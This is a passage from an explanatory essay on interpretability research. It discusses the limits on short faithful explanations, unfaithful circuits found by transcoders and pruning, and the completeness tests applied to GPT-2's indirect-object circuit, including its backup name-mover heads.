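The formula gives a length that is always enough, but many functions need far less. The average of ten inputs takes one line to describe. Rao states a minimum error for every smooth function at a given explanation length, which can't be right, because a constant function is smooth and has a short exact explanation. But a counting argument shows that some smooth functions need enormous explanations. Dividing each of ten inputs into four ranges makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells. If the output can either rise to 0.125 or fall to −0.125 at the centre of each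 cell, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of both. At least one of these functions therefore needs more than a million bits to be explained that accurately.

Real data seldom fill the whole space of possible inputs. A thousand measurements of a patient may vary together so closely that ten numbers nearly determine them all. Rao shows that the exponent is then about 10 instead of 1,000 if the explanation only has to be accurate on such data. The explanation may be badly wrong about a patient whose measurements don't follow the usual pattern.

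### Why a local explanation can be shorter

A local explanation needs to be accurate for fewer inputs. If a model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, then every input within δ ÷ L of a given case has an output within δ of that case's output. That one number therefore describes all their outputs to within δ, however many features the model has. Rao claims that the explanation's length grows only logarithmically even for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store a different output for each part of the neighbourhood. The proof supports the claim only where one number is enough. Such an explanation is accurate and very short, but "cases almost identical to this one get almost the same score" gives the reader little reason for the score.

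*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a better account of why local explanations can be short. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have 2^20 leaves, or about a million, but any one case follows a single path of at most 20 questions. The paper's algorithm finds the path for a given case by querying the model, without building the whole tree. The features on that path form a certificate, which means the model should usually give the same answer for other cases that share the same values for those features.

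Even here, shorter certificates can be less accurate. Suppose a model has 11 yes-or-no features and its answer follows the first, except that it gives the opposite answer in the ten cases that differ from a particular applicant only in one of the other ten features. A certificate that includes only the first feature is correct for 1,014 of the 1,024 cases that share the applicant's value for that feature, so it is wrong about 1% of the time. An exact certificate for this applicant has to include all 11 features.

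A good local explanation may also be hard to find. Even checking that a certificate has no exceptions can require exponentially many queries if nothing is assumed about the model. Blanc and colleagues avoid this by allowing some error and guaranteeing success in most cases rather than all.

### When the task itself is complicated

Rudin's proposal to use a readable model avoids the complexity gap, because the readable model has to match the black box's performance and not its individual outputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that this also has a limit. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer y to a question x with probability Q(y | x). Leaving out small terms, they prove that

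log₂(1 ÷ Q(y | x)) + (length of the explanation in bits) ≥ C(y | x),

where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a reader could use it to calculate the model's probabilities for every answer to x.

The proof turns the explanation into a program. Once the probabilities are known, a compression method can assign shorter codes to likelier answers, so the correct answer y takes about log₂(1 ÷ Q(y | x)) bits. The explanation and the code together produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. If that program has 10,000 bits and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 2^−1,000, the explanation needs at least about 9,000 bits.

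Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a task is complicated enough, no AI system can perform well and also have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem gives no limit for explanations that are almost completely faithful, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness a readable explanation has to lose.

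A task isn't complicated in the required sense just because its answers are long. It takes about 10,000 bits to record 10,000 coin tosses, but "heads and tails are equally likely" is a short and complete explanation of the best possible predictor. The theorem requires a long explanation only if the shortest program for the answers is longer than their unpredictability can account for. Nobody can calculate this for a real task. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complicated in this way. Their reason is that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived. The hypothesis seems plausible for text and images. For many tabular datasets, additive models predict nearly as well as far more complicated ones, which suggests that a short explanation can be enough.

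### Size, simplicity and readability

These theorems concern the function a model computes, not its number of weights, so a network with a billion weights may compute something simple. The counting argument covers all possible functions, most of which have no pattern, whereas developers train models on data with patterns. For example, a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything done by the networks that learned modular addition.

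A short description isn't always readable, either. "Return the nth digit of π" is a very short program, but nobody can look at it and say what it returns for n = 5,000. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, though they note that researchers' formulas for complexity all measure some kind of size.

Trees made from neural networks show how far length and readability can diverge. Once we know which ReLU units are passing on their sums and which are at zero, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses this to rewrite a network exactly as a tree, where each branch tests whether a unit is on and each leaf holds a weighted sum. For Olah's two-unit network, one test is enough. If x is positive, the output is x, and otherwise it is −x. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*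 (2023) proves that every ordinary layered ReLU network has an equivalent tree.

Aytekin also trained a network with four hidden units to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but no input can reach 11 of them. The other five give a complete description of the network:

| Input x | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
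| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

A reader can see that the network never learned that x and −x have the same square, since it gives 0.88 for −1 and 0.64 for 1. It also does badly outside the training range, giving 14.52 for the square of 5. The tree is much easier to understand than the network, although it takes 14 numbers to write down and the network takes 13.

This doesn't last as networks grow. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer mean at least 2^64 branches before any pruning. That figure can be far too high, because most of those branches may be impossible to reach. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows that if the number of inputs, outputs and layers stays fixed, the tree grows only as a power of the layers' width. With one input and one hidden layer, 64 units divide the line into at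 most 65 pieces. But with ten inputs, the same layer can produce about 184 billion pieces, too many for anyone to read.

Each question is also harder to read than in an ordinary tree, because it concerns a weighted sum of all the features. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, developed a faster way to build exact trees and extended it to more kinds of network, but they call the results "possibly too complex to understand". They therefore use the weighted sum at the relevant leaf to calculate how much each feature contributed to an output. The calculation is exact for every input that reaches the leaf, though in a large network those inputs may occupy only a tiny region.

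### Shorter proofs about a small network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network helps to describe it briefly. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. So "It returns the largest number" is a very short explanation with high fidelity, although specifying which lists a network gets wrong would take a much longer one.

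It also doesn't describe the mechanism. Each network has an attention layer that gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47.

The researchers used this account to prove that each network's accuracy was at least a certain figure. The simplest proof runs the network on every list. Other proofs use knowledge of the network to check fewer cases, and they assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of calculations it takes:

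| Proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Proofs that used more understanding were shorter but guaranteed less. Part of the reason is that the simplified account isn't completely faithful, because attention depends almost entirely, but not only, on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantees were better for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. More faithful understanding can therefore give a better guarantee without a longer proof.

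Despite the drop to 70%, the simplified account may be wrong less than 30% of the time. The proof has to assume that small errors in different parts of the network combine in the worst way, but in a real network they may partly cancel out. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing for this reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. So far the evidence comes from single-layer networks performing a very simple task.

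### Smoother heat maps

A saliency map of a ReLU network often looks like random speckle. Many methods therefore smooth it, for example by averaging each pixel's effect over noisy copies of the image. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods in effect explain a smoother surrogate for the network.

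In Olah's absolute-value network, for example, the output at x = 0.1 rises by 1 for each unit that x rises. Averaged over all the points from −0.4 to 0.6, the rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Someone who read 0.2 as the network's sensitivity at 0.1 would be badly wrong, but 0.2 is exactly how much the output rises as x goes from −0.4 to 0.6.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how grainy a heat map is by its average spatial frequency. They define the "explanation gap" as the difference in average frequency between the original network's map and the surrogate's. More smoothing makes a map simpler and widens the gap. The gap is a limited test of faithfulness because two equally grainy maps could highlight different pixels.

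They also got simpler maps without a surrogate by replacing ReLU with a smoother rule before training. On three sets of images, one at two resolutions, the networks with smoother rules had less grainy maps on average. These maps show the network's actual sensitivities, so they are faithful to it. But it is a different network from the one with ReLU, so this method doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

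### Explaining formulas in words

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, looked for the least detailed explanation that was still faithful. A program fitted formulas to five datasets, and a language model explained each formula in words. The model began with the overall trend and, if necessary, went through four more levels of detail, up to a full account of every term. A second copy of the model tried to reconstruct the formula from the explanation alone. An explanation passed if the outputs of the two formulas never differed by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on 200 test inputs.

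Of 250 runs, 84% produced an explanation that passed, and 57% did so at one of the two lowest levels. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. In four of the five datasets, the required level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas.

This is weak evidence that faithful explanations can stay simple as models grow. The formulas had only 3 to 17 parts, and a range that narrow tends to hide a relationship. The correlation also leaves out runs that failed, because they never reached a passing level, and the dataset with the lowest pass rate, 62%, had some of the largest formulas. The levels are a rough measure of detail too. The second lowest requires only each term and the direction of its effect, but nobody could recover most formulas to within 2% without their coefficients,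 so many of the explanations that passed probably contained more than the instructions required. The reader was a language model, and Mayrhuber and colleagues say that a study with people still has to show whether these explanations are useful.

One of their formulas could be greatly simplified with little loss of accuracy. The data came from a formula with four variables, a square root and a fraction, but the program found that the product of two of the variables accounted for 99.7% of the variation. This product is wrong for nearly every input, but usually by very little.

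### When the conflict is forced

Simplicity and faithfulness must conflict if the reader needs an exact account of what a model does on every input and the shortest such account is too long to read. Any explanation short enough to read then has to contain errors or leave some inputs out. This is probably true of large language models, although nobody has proved it for any of them.

It is often better to explain the model for only some inputs. Rao's theorem assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input, but an explanation doesn't have to. "For existing customers, the model goes by income" is both short and exact for the bank's three-feature model. An existing customer can rely on a statement like this, but a regulator who wants to check the whole model also needs an explanation for new applicants, and the full explanation may be long.

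The conflict between simplicity and faithfulness may be too slight to matter when a small error is acceptable, as with the networks that pick the largest number. Developers who haven't yet trained their model can choose one that is easier to explain, though this may reduce the model's accuracy instead of the explanation's faithfulness.

For a model that already exists, it is harder to tell whether simplicity and faithfulness must conflict. We can rule out a conflict by finding a short, faithful explanation, but failing to find one proves very little. Modular multiplication, for instance, seemed to have no simple explanation until someone found the right way to write the numbers.

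## Whether an explanation that matches the outputs has found the mechanism

Favoring short explanations can lead researchers to a false account of a model's mechanism, because a false account that matches the outputs is sometimes shorter than the true one. Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, so researchers have mostly studied this problem in small networks that they built themselves or can check in detail.

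### A unit for one repeated input

Olah's main experiment extends his absolute-value network to a list of numbers. Each input x_i has its own pair of units, which turn it into the output y_i.

Olah trained a transcoder to reproduce this network's outputs with as few active units as possible. When he drew the inputs at random, it learned almost exactly the network's own units. When he then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a unit that responds to p and outputs p. The network has no such unit and processes p like any other input.

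The sparsity penalty explains why. On p, the network's own method needs three active units, one for each 1, while a dedicated unit needs only itself to be active. If the penalty is λ per active unit, the dedicated unit reduces it by 2λ whenever p appears, an average of 2 × 0.05 × λ = 0.1λ per input. Doubling either λ or the share of inputs that are p doubles this reduction, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determines whether such units form.

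A simplified transcoder with invented weights shows the harm. Its inputs are never negative. Its dedicated unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 for p. Its unit for the first number computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 for p, and the second and third numbers have similar units. Olah saw the ordinary units shift so that they stayed inactive on p. The transcoder's output is correct for (1, 0, 0), but for (0.6, 0.6, 0) it returns (0, 0, 0), while the network returns (0.6, 0.6, 0). If two of these numbers are rarely nonzero together in the training data, the average error stays small.

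Real models probably memorise some inputs, so a transcoder unit dedicated to a single input isn't always a mistake. To tell whether it is, someone has to compare the unit with the model.

### Matching derivatives

Olah proposes comparing derivatives as well as outputs. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. If x₁ rises by 0.1 from its value in p, the network's y₁ rises by 0.1, and y₂ and y₃ stay the same. In the simplified transcoder, all three rise by 0.1. The two produce the same output for p but differ in which inputs affect which parts of it.

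The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the first three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the transcoder's has 1 in all nine places, so the squared differences add up to 6. Olah adds this sum to the quantity that training minimises. A large layer's full Jacobian would take too much computation, so he compares how the network and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same result on average. In his example, this removed the dedicated unit, although some of the ordinary units remained slightly inaccurate.

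The method works because matching the derivatives at an input is much like matching the outputs at nearby inputs. But a transcoder can match the derivatives without reproducing the mechanism by using units with large weights that are barely active, since these have large derivatives and add little to the usual penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten units that also serve other purposes, Olah expects its derivatives to show one large effect and nine small ones that come from those other purposes, and an exact match would reproduce this clutter too. He calls the work very preliminary and tried the method only on toy networks.

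### Which transcoder features belong to the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared derivatives in real language models and examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Some transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron (one of the network's own units). In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of all features but 58% to 83% of activations.

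In one layer of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the transcoder's derivatives had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the smallest pair, about 9,800 of about 32,000 features appeared in both transcoders, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. A feature that disappears when the transcoder is retrained is hard to regard as part of the model.

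The other features may still be informative, since many respond to particular two-word phrases, which almost no single neuron does. Their low similarity isn't conclusive, because a concept spread over many neurons would blur the derivatives, as Olah describes. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only derivatives, not whether the features correctly predict the effects of interventions.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, checked a transcoder against known units. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer to be active at once, and then trained a transcoder of the same size to imitate one layer. The transcoder's error was only 1% of the variation in the layer's output. For each unit in the layer, they also found the transcoder unit whose contribution to the output was most similar. The average similarity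 was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between the two contributions. A sparse autoencoder, an older method that re-encodes a layer's output without using its input, scored 0.465.

Transcoders therefore recover a good part of the true structure, but much less than one would expect from a 1% error in the output. The conditions were also favourable, since this transcoder had the right number of units and the right number of active ones. Researchers don't know either number for an ordinary model.

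### A two-step network explained in one step

An explanation can also leave out a whole step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the kind of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used for attribution graphs, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

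e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If c and d also differ, either g or h is 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum in the second layer is 1 − 1, so i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that supplied the final answer directly. A simplified table needs only one feature for each of the four inputs with a true answer. One of these features computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Anyone who read the mechanism from this transcoder would conclude that the network finds its answer in one step, but the network can't give an answer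 without its second-layer unit. Training a separate transcoder for each layer recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the lookup table because some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce e, f, g and h. If one of them also supplies the final answer, no extra feature is needed, whereas a second-layer feature would add to the number of active features. Some versions of the penalty also include the weights that connect a feature to each layer's output, but they use the combined length of these weights. One feature with two sets of weights of length 1 then adds √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 to the penalty, while two features with one such set each add 2. For ten layers, the figures are 3.16 and 10.

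One fix the researchers suggest is to apply a separate penalty for each layer. A reader of an early version of the study had tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The researchers also suggest letting each feature contribute only to the next few layers.

They concede that a lookup table may be impractical for problems with more inputs. With ten pairs instead of two, it would need 2^10 = 1,024 entries, while a two-step network would need only 21 units. This is somewhat reassuring, but only one entry is active at a time, so a penalty on active features doesn't discourage a long table if the transcoder is wide enough to hold it.

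### Signs of the same problem in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders, which each imitate one layer, had similar numbers in every layer. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all the contributions to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the single-layer graphs came fairly evenly from all layers.

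The two kinds of graph can also suggest different mechanisms for the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the Gemma model correctly predicts "sell" at the end of that phrase. The single-layer graph includes a group of features for forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs, so the model seems to combine general grammar with something it memorised. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features, and there the model seems to rely on memorisation alone.

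The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new texts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control texts. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. This evidence favours the single-layer account but isn't conclusive, because changing a feature can affect the output even if that feature wasn't the main reason for the model's original answer. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right in this case.

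Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They call this finding preliminary too.

### Circuits for a task the model never learned

Researchers who prune a network can find mechanisms it doesn't use, even though they aren't fitting a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues pruned their weight-sparse language models to find the smallest circuit for each task. Another researcher repeated this work with different tasks and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones and that the circuits looked readable. Further tests cast doubt on whether the models used those circuits.

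In one test, the researcher ran the pruning program on a nonsense task. The model normally continues a prompt such as "when Rita went home," with "she", and one about Leo with "he". The researcher looked for a circuit that would continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task had about 10 units.

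Pruning can create an ability because parts of a network often cancel each other out. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. Together they have no effect, but pruning the second makes the network favour "is". There are about 10^57 ways to choose 30 units from 1,000, so a program that searches for a choice that performs well has many chances to find one that does so through this kind of accident.

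Units also changed roles after pruning. One unit was active for male names in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it gave a negative signal for female names. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, an attention layer picked out the name in the sentence, but in one circuit it weighted every word equally and relied on units that responded only to names.

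The most revealing test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs scored well on the original prompts. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they can't be what the full model uses.

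A rescaling step near the end of the network may contribute to the problem. Pruning leaves smaller activations, which this step enlarges, so a weak signal from a few units can decide the output. When the researcher kept the rescaling as it was in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance. These circuits handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

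The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The circuits that Gao and colleagues published may also be better than the replication's. Gao and colleagues froze the units outside a circuit at their average activations. The researcher instead set them to zero because this made circuits smaller, but later doubted that choice.

Gao and colleagues also removed only the circuit's units from the full model, which then performed badly. That check would expose the nonsense circuit, because in that case the full model can't do the task even with the units in place. But it wouldn't show whether the units play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. Their account of the bracket-counting circuit has better support, because they used it to correctly predict a mistake the model makes.

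### Several circuits for one behaviour

The pruning runs also show that the same procedure can produce different circuits for one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that the observed data can't single out one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites an exhaustive search of toy networks in which several circuits satisfied the field's usual criteria. Even for a single circuit, more than one description of what its parts do could satisfy those criteria.

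The blog post *poking and editing the circuits* describes a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Two of its circuits matched the full network equally well on ordinary inputs, on inputs with added noise and on inputs far outside the training range. Overwriting units that the circuits shared with the full network separated them slightly, because one circuit predicted the resulting changes better. But forcing units outside the circuits to extreme values changed the full network's output in a way that neither circuit could account for.

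Different circuits may be parts of the same mechanism, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of these groups shared were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The extraction program seems to have found different parts of one mechanism that has some redundancy.

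Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The researchers also found that a common way of scoring circuits inflated their apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected unit, even those that the circuit leaves out.

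Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied the opposite case, in which different mechanisms produce the same outputs. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two used counting to detect duplicates. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate, but Sun and Toneva could tell the algorithms apart by comparing the networks' internal activations. The average similarity between sorting and counting networks was 0.01 on their scale from 0 to 1. The comparison shows whether two networks probably work in the same way, but it doesn't identify the mechanism they use.

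### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

In the discussion of the XOR study, one reader cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and no one could tell them apart from their outputs.

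This disagreement doesn't affect the XOR network itself, because its true mechanism and the simplified lookup table make different predictions for inputs other than 1 and −1:

| a, b, c, d | Real network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, e is 2, so i is 1 even though c and d are the same. Derivatives at the 16 ordinary inputs would be a less reliable test. The network and the table follow the same formula for small changes where both pairs differ, and both outputs stay at 0 where neither pair differs. At the remaining eight inputs, the network is exactly at its threshold, so the result depends on the direction of the change. If two mechanisms give the same outputs for all possible inputs, their derivatives match too, and this test can't distinguish them.

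Someone who only runs a model unchanged has little reason to choose between two such mechanisms, but developers also edit models. If they delete the XOR network's second-layer unit, the network always outputs 0, while a person who trusted the lookup table would expect no change. So the effects of interventions can distinguish mechanisms even when the outputs of the unedited models can't. If we count claims about these effects as predictions, the two sides nearly agree. They would still differ over whether it matters how an unedited model reaches its answer, for example whether it calculates a sum or remembers it.

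### Removing parts in any combination

Most tests of a circuit remove everything outside it at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this test is too weak. They divide a network's weights into many simple parts that add up to the original and train a second network to estimate which parts matter for each input. Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged.

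If one part of a model adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so an explanation that omits both would pass the usual test. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important. Their test should also expose a nonsense circuit that works only because opposing units are missing, since partly restoring those units would change the circuit's answers.

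They give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate part to reproduce the model's output on each training input, then declares that part the only one that matters for that input. This explanation passes the usual test perfectly, even though its author never looked inside the model. It fails the stricter test, because parts meant for other inputs remain in place and interfere with the answer. That test helps rule out lookup tables like the one in the XOR study.

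Nobody can try every combination of parts, since even 30 parts can be present or absent in more than a billion ways. Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and use an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging one. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts in use, of which about 205 mattered at any position in a text. They measured damage by how far the model's predictions moved, with 0 meaning no change. The damage was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore have a large effect on the model's predictions.

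Bushnaq and colleagues want better results than this, but they don't think an explanation has to survive every possible attack. An adversary can defeat an explanation that is accurate for nearly every purpose by combining tiny, accidental effects from parts that an input hardly uses. They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which parts people might realistically remove, and on which inputs, and requiring the explanation to hold in those cases.

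## How much of a trained model has been reconstructed

A reconstruction may describe only part of the model, even if every step in it is real. Researchers may have studied a single task, left some of the computation unexplained, or held parts of the network fixed while they traced the rest. They may also have missed parts that act only when others fail.

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The researchers called this task indirect object identification, because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

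Wang and colleagues found that the model does the task roughly by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. The model has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that have their own attention weights, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

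If the account is right that the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, and it did. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect.

But the circuit covers very little of what GPT-2 small does. All the ordinary sentences came from 15 templates, and the circuit explains only the choice between two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and the circuit doesn't explain which other words received the rest, or why the model predicts a name at all. To isolate the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages over similar sentences about three different people, which preserve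 whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that replacing the activations with zeros would have made predicting a name part of the task.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, K any set of heads in the circuit, and M − K the model with those heads removed. Let F be the average difference between the scores for the right and wrong names.

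| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | 3.10 against 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | F(C − K) is close to F(M − K) for every K | Gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head, there is some K whose removal makes that head matter | Every head changes F by at least 1% of 3.56 |

Faithfulness here means only that the circuit performs the task about as well as the model. Completeness is harder to achieve. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, an explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model works as before.

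When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one function, the circuit's and the model's scores stayed close. They then had a program choose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced the gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) The sets the program chose mixed heads with different functions, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

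A smaller circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that the smaller one was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would not have revealed that it lacked important parts.

### Parts that act only when others fail

The smaller circuit lacked, among other things, a group of heads that the researchers had discovered by accident. They had removed all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the score difference fell by only 5%. The heads in this group, which normally contribute little to the answer, had taken over the copying.

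Wang and colleagues added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Four of them closely resembled ordinary name movers, but one normally copied the name of the person giving the object, which is the wrong answer. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

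An account of an ordinary run can omit the backups and still be right about that run. But if a developer relied on that account and deleted the name movers to stop the model from copying names, the model would still copy them.

Attribution graphs are similarly limited because they show only the features active on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer, and other features that suppress these when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invented an answer may require knowing why the declining features were inactive. The researchers found the declining features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, it is hard to know which of millions of inactive features to look for.

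### What later tests found

The 87% faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers run the test. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name by a larger margin than the model's did. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave some scores below zero.

The percentage also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's score difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging the differences first gives 1.65 ÷ 2.05, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides variation between sentences. On some sentences, the circuit's score difference was hundreds of times the model's.

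*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases by combining 1,000 sentences with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. It measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's, where zero means no difference. The average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model that the circuit omits. Their test was harsher than the original one, because the replacement activations could come from sentences about other places and objects. A circuit for another task, completing a range of years, did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

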